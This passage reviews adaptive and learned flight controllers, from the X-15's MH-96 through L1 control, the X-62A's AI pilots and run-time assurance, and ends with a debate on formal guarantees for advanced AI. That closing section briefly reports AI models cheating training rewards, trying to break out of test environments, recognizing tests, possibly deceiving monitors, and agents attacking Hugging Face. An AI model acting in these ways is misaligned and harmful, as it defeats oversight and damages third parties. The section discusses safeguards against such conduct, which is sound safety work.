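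A companion simulation by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, gives a better idea of what the adaptation contributed. They used a similar two-layer controller on an X-15 model climbing from 50,000 to 100,000 feet, and cut one control surface's effectiveness by 20 per cent. The baseline layer alone became unstable, the adaptive layer alone remained stable but oscillated, and the two together followed the commands well.

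This is good evidence that adaptation rescued that particular baseline, but the baseline was unusually fragile. In theory, an LQ controller at a fixed operating point tolerates losing up to half its control effectiveness. The instability presumably came from something outside that theory, such as the changing flight condition or the unbalanced forces after the fault. A more robust fixed controller might have survived the fault without adapting.

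A simulation of one mission with one fault cannot show that a controller would have kept all 199 X-15 flights safe. Some of those flights had problems that no control law could have solved, such as the loss of both power units on Knight's flight in June 1967.

The better-known version of the study is *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), which won the IEEE Control Systems Society's award for outstanding paper in its magazine in 2011. Its abstract describes the conclusion more cautiously, as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios. The abstract also names the new controller after its ability to accommodate magnitude saturation, the limit on how far a control surface can move, but does not mention a limit on how fast it can move.

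### What the proof covers

In their stability proof for the new controller, Jang and colleagues separate the aircraft's slowly changing speed and altitude from its fast rotations, and replace the equations for the fast motion with linear ones that hold near the planned path. Their theorem guarantees that every signal stays bounded if the commanded speed and altitude change slowly enough, the operating points are close enough together and the reference model also changes slowly. They judge that their simulation, which used 44 operating points, met these conditions, but they give no numerical limits for the X-15.

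The linear equations leave out a remainder, which the theorem treats as small when the first two conditions hold. Part of this remainder grows with the square of the aircraft's departure from the planned motion, so that part is about 900 times as large at 30 degrees as at 1 degree. The proof is therefore informative about an aircraft near its planned path but provides little information about one in a spin. The theorem also doesn't account for the limits on the control surfaces, for which the X-15 study cites separate work.

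For a linear aircraft, the adaptive controller is provably stable after any partial loss of control effectiveness, at any adaptation rate. Dydek measured some of the difference between this theory and a nonlinear model. He started the model at 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, then reduced the right control surface's effectiveness and commanded an aggressive manoeuvre at the same moment. He counted a run as a failure if the aircraft sank below 55,000 feet or the simulation needed extremely small time steps to continue, usually because the controller was oscillating too fast for real hardware.

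The adaptive controller tolerated much larger losses than the baseline alone, but not the unlimited losses that the linear theory allows. The test condition, 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, was also milder than the accident. Its dynamic pressure is about 700 pounds per square foot, little more than half what the X-15 met just before it broke up.

The approach used for the X-15 has also been applied to a transport aircraft. In a report for NASA, Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010) combined a linear-quadratic (LQ) baseline controller with adaptation that accounts for saturation, to protect the aircraft in adverse conditions.

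### Adding the missing rate limit

Gaudio and co-authors later designed an adaptive controller for control surfaces that are limited in both how far and how fast they can move, in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019). A filter between the controller and the surface keeps the commanded rate within the surface's limit. One of their earlier designs had only a soft limit, which the commanded rate could exceed.

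A simple filter of this kind moves its output at a rate per second of 20 times the remaining difference between output and command, up to 26 degrees per second. If the controller commands a further 10 degrees, the filter moves at 26 degrees per second instead of the 200 it would reach without the limit. Within 1.3 degrees of the target, it slows down and behaves like an ordinary lag with a time constant of a twentieth of a second. The surface can follow the filter closely, so the controller can calculate how much of its command is missing.

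The filter adds its own lag, so Gaudio and co-authors needed an adaptation rule for a higher relative degree. They also used only measured inputs and outputs, and allowed several of each. Other designers have slowed the reference model instead, so that following it does not require more than the control surfaces can deliver.

These methods stop the controller from adapting to an error that a different gain could not remove. They don't make the tail move faster, however, so its corrections can still come too late. If the aircraft is unstable without the controller, some departures will still be too large to recover from.

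Saturation is also a problem for fixed-gain controllers. In 2026, modern methods for designing robust autopilots still often neglected it. Engineers add corrections called anti-windup afterwards, but these typically deal with position limits, not rate limits.

### The F-15 and the F/A-18

NASA tested neural-network adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. The baseline controller used dynamic inversion, which calculates the control movements needed to cancel the aircraft's modelled behaviour and replace it with the desired behaviour. A small neural network added corrections and adjusted its weights in flight. Its adjustment rule included a leak like the *e*-modification's. For the *e*-modification, a Lyapunov proof can show that errors stay bounded under idealized conditions.

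In one series of flights, the engineers simulated a jam in one half of the horizontal tail and asked the pilots to fly in formation with another aircraft. NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the pilots also tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. A stability proof for the aircraft and the network does not cover the pilot, who also supplies feedback and changes his technique when the aircraft responds differently. For protection, the F-15 team could switch back to the aircraft's conventional controls.

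NASA then tried simpler adaptive controllers on a full-scale F/A-18. The simplest used a gradient rule to adjust one parameter in pitch and one in roll. A second used a more elaborate rule, and a third also added another parameter in each axis. All three added their corrections to a dynamic-inversion baseline. Pilots compared them with that baseline under simulated failures that reduced the aircraft's stability or coupled pitch with roll.

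Pavlock, Larson and Less present this work in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* as a way to improve safety after structural damage and similar failures. NASA's engineers concluded that adaptation could help in such cases, but that its nonlinear, changing behaviour remained hard to verify by the usual methods, which is why they tested such simple designs. As on the F-15, the pilot could return to the aircraft's standard control system.

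### L1 control with pilots

In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) wanted controllers that respond predictably and whose performance degrades gracefully when something goes wrong. NASA flew L1 control on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner, with simulated faults and at high angles of attack, where an airliner's behaviour is hard to predict. A safety pilot could take over by radio.

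L1 control later flew on a Learjet operated by the test company Calspan. The Learjet's computers can make it handle like a much worse aircraft, while a safety pilot keeps the ordinary controls. Engineers could therefore worsen the handling suddenly and see whether the L1 controller restored it, without the crew's survival depending on the controller.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School also tested an L1 controller from the University of Illinois. According to the caption of Edwards Air Force Base's photograph *X-15 in flight*, the school had validated this "much more robust adaptive controller", which was designed for any aircraft with electronic controls. The caption also quotes a NASA report that blamed the X-15 crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". It is odd to call that controller, the MH-96, stable, since it had no stability proof and drove the tail into a limit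 cycle.

L1 control has theoretical error bounds, but they hold only if the aircraft meets the theory's assumptions. When L1 adaptation is very fast, it behaves much like a fixed linear controller, so engineers testing it can estimate its tolerance for delay with ordinary methods. This may have made it easier to accept on a piloted aircraft.

### Learn-to-Fly

Engineers usually settle on an aircraft's control laws after wind-tunnel tests, flight tests and analysis. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project aimed to replace much of this process with an aircraft that builds its own aerodynamic model in flight and adjusts its controller accordingly. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) reports on five configurations that NASA flew with a small fixed-wing drone.

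The system moved the control surfaces in small patterns made of many sine waves to gather informative data. Each surface had a different pattern so that its effects could be distinguished from the others'. A program chose which terms to include in the aerodynamic model and fitted them to the data, updating the model five times a second. A dynamic-inversion controller used this model to calculate its commands 50 times a second. L1 control corrected for differences between the model and the aircraft's actual behaviour.

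Learning and stability conflicted, as Feldbaum had argued in about 1960. In simulation, a controller that suppressed disturbances too well also suppressed the movements the system needed to learn how the aircraft responded.

On the first two flights, a pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by radio while the system learned, then handed over control. The first flight used only dynamic inversion, and the second added L1 control. Both controllers followed their commands well, with small steady errors in yaw on the first flight and in pitch on the second. Snyder and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison, because each controller had a different learned model.

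The other three flights were harder. The engineers used a hidden feedback loop to make the aircraft less stable, so the learning system had to learn while keeping it in the air. In two of the flights, the loop moved the left elevator in response to the angle of attack, so that when the nose rose, the elevator pushed it further up. The learning system could not measure or command that elevator, and it started with a model of a stable aircraft.

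The engineers expressed the instability as the static margin, which is positive when extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity and tends to bring the nose back. At a margin of about −10 per cent of the wing's chord, the ground pilot could keep the aircraft level with large stick movements. At −16.4 per cent he could barely control it, even at or near full stick. The automatic system stabilized the aircraft and flew it between its waypoints in both cases. At −16.4 per cent, the aircraft went through a couple of pitch oscillations before the system had enough data to detect the instability and change its gain.

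On the third flight, the engineers used the flaps to disturb the roll. They had wanted any roll motion to double in half a second, but the hidden loop made the aircraft only neutrally stable. The pilot could fly it with difficulty. The automatic system settled after a few large oscillations.

Snyder and colleagues believe that L1 control kept the aircraft stable during the first seconds, while the model was wrong. That is plausible, but they never flew the destabilized aircraft without L1 control because they considered it too risky. The flights therefore show that the complete system worked, but not that it would have failed without L1 control.

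The system as flown also lacked a stability proof. Each time the aircraft updated its model, the desired response and the Lyapunov function changed. In the analysis, an update could multiply the function's value by up to 4.5, after which the value decayed at a rate of at least 0.7 per second. To be sure of cancelling the increase, the aircraft had to keep the same model for ln(4.5)/0.7, or about 2.15 seconds.

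It actually updated every 0.2 seconds. The Lyapunov function is guaranteed to decay by only about 13 per cent in that time, so by these figures it could grow nearly fourfold with every update. Snyder and colleagues looked for other Lyapunov functions that would allow such short intervals but found none.

They suggest several reasons why this did not matter in flight. They had allowed for a very wide range of possible responses, the condition was sufficient but not necessary, and the desired response stopped changing after a few seconds of learning. These explanations are reasonable and consistent with the flights, but there is still no proof for the first few seconds, when the model was least accurate and changing fastest.

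The proof also assumed that the unknown effects entered at the same point as the controls. Snyder and colleagues thought the real errors had probably violated this assumption, and the aircraft did not follow its commands as closely as their theorem suggested. The controller also ignored the engine's thrust, which the learning program could not separate from the aerodynamic forces. The main safeguard was therefore the ground pilot, who handled every takeoff and landing and could intervene at any time. He could also make the aircraft stable again by switching off the hidden loop.

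### Operational use

Adaptive controllers remain uncommon in regular service, partly because they are hard to certify. Dydek explained in 2007 that engineers approve conventional flight controllers largely by their gain and phase margins, which show how much extra gain or lag the loop can tolerate. These margins apply only to linear loops, and an adaptive loop is intentionally nonlinear. In 2006, Boeing reported flight tests of an adaptive autopilot on guided bombs, where an error would not endanger a crew.

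The most relevant successor to the MH-96 is NASA's adaptive controller for launch vehicles, by Orr and VanZwieten. Orr later traced the X-15's oscillation to its filters. He and VanZwieten wrote that many adaptive schemes are mathematically rigorous but look like a "black box" to cautious engineers. They argued for designing the adaptive part around the particular vehicle.

The controller multiplies the gain of a conventional, scheduled controller by an adjustable factor. The factor rises when the rocket strays too far from a reference model and falls when oscillation appears in a chosen frequency band, much like the gain in the MH-96. When neither happens, a leak term pulls the factor back towards 1. Fixed limits keep it between 0.5 and 2.

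These limits correct a weakness of the MH-96, whose single maximum gain was far too high for dense air. In the launch-vehicle design, the maximum gain is always twice the scheduled gain, so it falls when the scheduled gain falls. Engineers can check the vehicle's stability at both limits with ordinary linear methods. These checks do not prove stability while the gain is changing, but the limits restrict how far the adaptation rule can wrongly move the gain.

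NASA tested the design in 2013 on its F/A-18, which was made to imitate the slow response of a large rocket. It then included the design in the flight control system of its Artemis Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, which first flew in November 2022.

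## What do controllers that learn without proofs rely on instead?

Most learned controllers that fly today stop learning before takeoff. Engineers train a neural network in simulation, freeze its parameters and load it into the aircraft, where it responds to the same measurements in the same way on every flight. The MH-96, by contrast, kept adjusting itself in flight, although it changed only one gain per axis and followed a fixed rule.

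The X-15 case is still relevant to frozen controllers. Orr traced the final oscillation to the filters, which were fixed and had been designed without allowing for the servo's behaviour at its rate limit. A frozen network can contain the same kind of error if its simulator leaves out a limit of the real aircraft. The gain changer's failure to lower the gain is a closer parallel for controllers that learn in flight.

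Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the close ties between reinforcement learning and adaptive control to the early 1990s. A neural network typically approximates either the best total score obtainable from each state or the best action to take there. Feldbaum's conflict between probing a system and keeping it stable appears in machine learning as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploring in a simulator uses only computer time, which is a good reason to finish learning before flight.

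### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft or be flown by software. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, in which AI agents performed advanced fighter manoeuvres. According to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, the agents came from four companies and the tests covered 17 hours. The agents may not have been built entirely through learning. Shield AI, one of the companies, says in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

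The testers told ADBR that they had no major problems but found differences from the simulations. The agents later flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second apart.

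The laboratory calls this the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. The claim depends on the word "autonomy", because a neural network that adjusted its weights in flight was already correcting the flight controls of NASA's F-15 in the 2000s.

A later agent from Lockheed Martin learned to evade missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* reports that it trained for hours on billions of simulated missions. In flight, it took control when the system detected a simulated missile launch, and manoeuvred without the pilot touching the stick. Defence Industry Europe reports more than 100 test points and describes new monitoring algorithms that measured how closely the real flights matched the simulations. In The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), Lockheed Martin,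 assessing its own product, says it proved that such agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time".

These trials were simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A trials did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Tests with live sensor data followed in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, in which AI agents used an infrared sensor to find the target. The term "AI agents" does not establish that they were produced by reinforcement learning.

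Instead of a proof, the X-62A relies on a safety pilot and set limits. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot is aboard for every flight. The aircraft also has a safety trip system meant to end a test when the aircraft leaves those limits. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that this design lets the team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The agents therefore learn from flying, but only between flights. Aerospace Testing International describes ground tests of further rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaching limits set by its users.

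A human supervisor is a useful safeguard only if he can recognize the fault in time. Adams could have disengaged the MH-96 at any point on Flight 3-65, but he had no indication that its gain was too high. A safety pilot on the X-62A has a better chance of recognizing a fault, because supervising the software is his main job and the flight has been planned around that job.

### Learned drone racers

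The record of failures is clearer for racing drones, because crashes are cheap enough to allow. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced a small quadrotor called Swift against three human champions. Swift trained in simulation, flew with an onboard camera and computer, and won 15 of 25 races.

Swift won most of its races but lost about a third of them to collisions, four with its opponent and four with a gate. It lost two others because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, and its vision system relied on the course looking much as it had in training.

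They also had to correct the simulator, so they recorded real flights, modelled how the drone's motion and its position estimates differed from the simulation, and continued training with those differences included. The resulting controller did not learn during races. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, whose neural network commanded the motors directly, beat former human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

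Neither result included a proof of stability for the whole drone. Training in simulation and practice flights made success likely, and a small drone on a closed course could do little damage when it failed.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller fly the aircraft while a simpler system checks whether the aircraft is still safe. If the aircraft comes too close to a limit, a backup controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the backup and the rule for switching to it.

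The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it expects a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that intervenes more gradually. They ran 14 tests of it on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024.

The designers first define a safety function *h* that is positive when the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, *h* is the height above that floor. An aircraft just above the floor in a steep dive still has a positive *h* but can no longer avoid crossing the floor, so the system also needs a backup manoeuvre. In these tests, the backup was a level turn through 180 degrees.

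During the flight, the computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began at once. It finds the smallest value of *h* along the predicted path and also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. The smaller of the two results is the margin *m*. As long as *m* is positive, the aircraft has a safe way out. The system then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

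*u* = (1 − λ)*u*ₚ + λ*u*_b, with λ = e^(−β*m*) for positive *m*.

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. When *m* reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace. A level turn has a radius of *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where φ is the bank angle, so at 60 degrees of bank the aircraft needs 2.35 kilometres to turn away. The following table takes β as 1 per kilometre and ignores the time needed to roll into the turn. The real system converted distance into time to collision, but the principle is the same.

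| Distance to the boundary | Margin after the backup turn | Backup's share of the command |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 5.65 km | 0.4% |
| 5 km | 2.65 km | 7% |
| 3 km | 0.65 km | 52% |
| 2.35 km | 0 km | 100% |

The pilots tried to break the limits, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within its airspace and altitude limits throughout. In one test, the system banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it from crossing a boundary. Holding altitude at that angle takes 3.9 g, just under the designers' limit of 4 g.

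The measured load sometimes exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g. The designers had limited the commanded load and assumed that the aircraft would follow the command with a first-order lag, which never overshoots, but the real actuators were more complicated. Rohrs and colleagues had shown how badly omitted lags could disrupt an adaptive controller with a stability proof, but here the designers could fix the problem by slightly lowering the commanded limit.

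The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them, because λ rose and fell as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced this motion but left the pilot with less authority. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the system did not control speed.

The guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass with no wind, no sideslip and zero angle of attack. The backup turn also assumes the aircraft is upright. The X-15 came out of its spin upside down, with its tail about to reach its rate limit, so a backup designed on these assumptions would not have guaranteed its recovery. Any run-time assurance system has to keep the aircraft out of such a state, because it may have nothing safe to switch to there.

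Singletary and colleagues intend their system for AI pilots too, but in these flights it supervised only a human. The proof applies to both in principle, because it allows almost any command. But a learned agent might spend much more time at the limits than a test pilot does if its training rewards it for flying there.

### Certificates learned with the controller

Another approach is to train a controller and then prove that the finished version is stable. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, which nobody can work out by hand for a neural network. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains a second network to serve as that function. Such a function is called a certificate because anyone can check it without knowing how it was trained.

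Training starts with a sample of states and adjusts both networks until the certificate is positive at those states and decreases as the controller acts. A program called a solver then searches the whole chosen region, including the gaps between the samples, for a state where either condition fails. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the sample. The process ends when the solver proves that both conditions hold throughout the region, except in a small area around the target state, which the check leaves out because the solver has finite precision.

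The search takes the most computation. The aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used has eight variables. Trying 100 values of each would mean checking 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take a computer nearly four months at a billion per second and would still leave the points between those values unchecked. Solvers search more efficiently than this, but their computing time also grows steeply with the number of variables, so the early demonstrations used small systems such as an inverted pendulum.

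A certificate also proves stability only for the model, which may differ from the real plant. In Rohrs's example, the designer assumes the plant is a first-order lag. For that model, the square of the output is a valid certificate at every positive feedback gain, and a solver would confirm it, but the real plant becomes unstable at a gain of about 17.

Researchers have also used machine learning to find barrier functions, which certify that a system cannot leave a safe region. Singletary and colleagues found such work for fixed-wing aircraft only in theory and simulation. If a controller learns in flight, any change to the network's parameters can invalidate the certificate. A solver would have to check each update before the aircraft used it, or the designers would have to prove in advance that all permitted updates were safe.

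### Simulation and staged tests

Tests require conditions like those the controller will meet in service and a way to survive failures, but not a simplified set of equations or a backup manoeuvre. The X-62A team made failures survivable by staging its tests, with defensive manoeuvres before head-on passes, and by keeping a pilot on board.

Lockheed Martin's monitors address the first requirement. If the real aircraft starts to behave differently from the simulator, the agent's billions of practice missions become less relevant, and the crew should trust the agent less. A monitor can detect such a difference only after it appears, and only in the quantities the monitor measures.

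The number of tests also limits what they can show. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so a hundred trials without a failure are still compatible with a rate of about 3 per cent. The third X-15 had flown 64 times without breaking up before Flight 3-65, which was compatible with a risk of almost 5 per cent per flight. The two earlier losses of roll control were better evidence about the risk than the 64 safe landings.

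This method can't practically show that a system meets airliner standards, under which a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate directly would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Test pilots improve on random trials by seeking out the worst conditions, but they can only test the ones they think of.

Updating an agent makes it harder to combine evidence from different flights. The version that flies a few hours after an update is a new controller, and the earlier flights are evidence for it only if it behaves like the old one. The X-62A's quick updates are safe mainly because the trip system and the pilot stay the same.

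### What aviation regulators accept

Civil aviation regulators have mostly written their guidance for models that stay fixed in service. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second issue of its guidance, covering models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the same year, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

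In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain. Developers must also control its configuration, and operators must watch for declining performance and for data that drift from the training data. The paper gives no rule for approving a controller that changes itself in flight, but it says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", so new learning would presumably require new evidence.

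A developer can still improve the model after approval by collecting data in service, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the new version as a change. This resembles the X-62A's updates between flights, except that those took a few hours' work and these need a regulator's review.

EASA is also still preparing its rules for AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist or work with people, including those that use supervised and unsupervised learning. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to different areas of aviation.

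EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft newly covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which may operate with no person present. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a controller, so guidance on it does not by itself allow a controller to keep learning in service.

EASA also cautions that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training and alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover. By that standard, Adams was poorly equipped to supervise the MH-96.

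The Air Force approves flights of the X-62A test aircraft, while NASA approved a gain that adapts in flight, within fixed limits, for its Moon rocket.

### The argument over advanced AI

Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI should need a formal guarantee before it is deployed. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed requiring one, based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

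They argue against relying on tests because a capable system will meet situations that its testers did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

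In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected to the proposal, arguing that a proof concerns a model of the world and that nobody has models of biology or human society detailed enough to rule out the most serious threats. Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that the model does not have to be exact. Where knowledge is incomplete, it can allow a range of possible outcomes, and the proof must hold for all of them. However, if the range is very wide, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

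OpenAI has relied on tests, monitoring and documented arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

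OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The same problem applies to formal guarantees, since a world model or specification written for one level may not suit the next.

OpenAI has practical evidence in mind. "How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways", in The Indian Express, lists measures to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, attempts to break out of the training environment before a model does, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm. Developers should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell the test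 from real use. The guidelines cover training but not deployment.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI uses several safeguards so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone and began training frontier models without live internet access. Several layers give much better protection than one if their failures are independent, but a model capable enough to deceive its monitors might also be the most likely to escape its test environment.

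Supporters of formal guarantees can point out that such a case never shows how likely a disaster is. In later proposals, OpenAI partly accepts that developers may have to wait for better evidence. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. They warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

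The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to A News, OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity can help compare how advanced models are, but developers would need separate evidence that their monitors can detect what the models do wrong.
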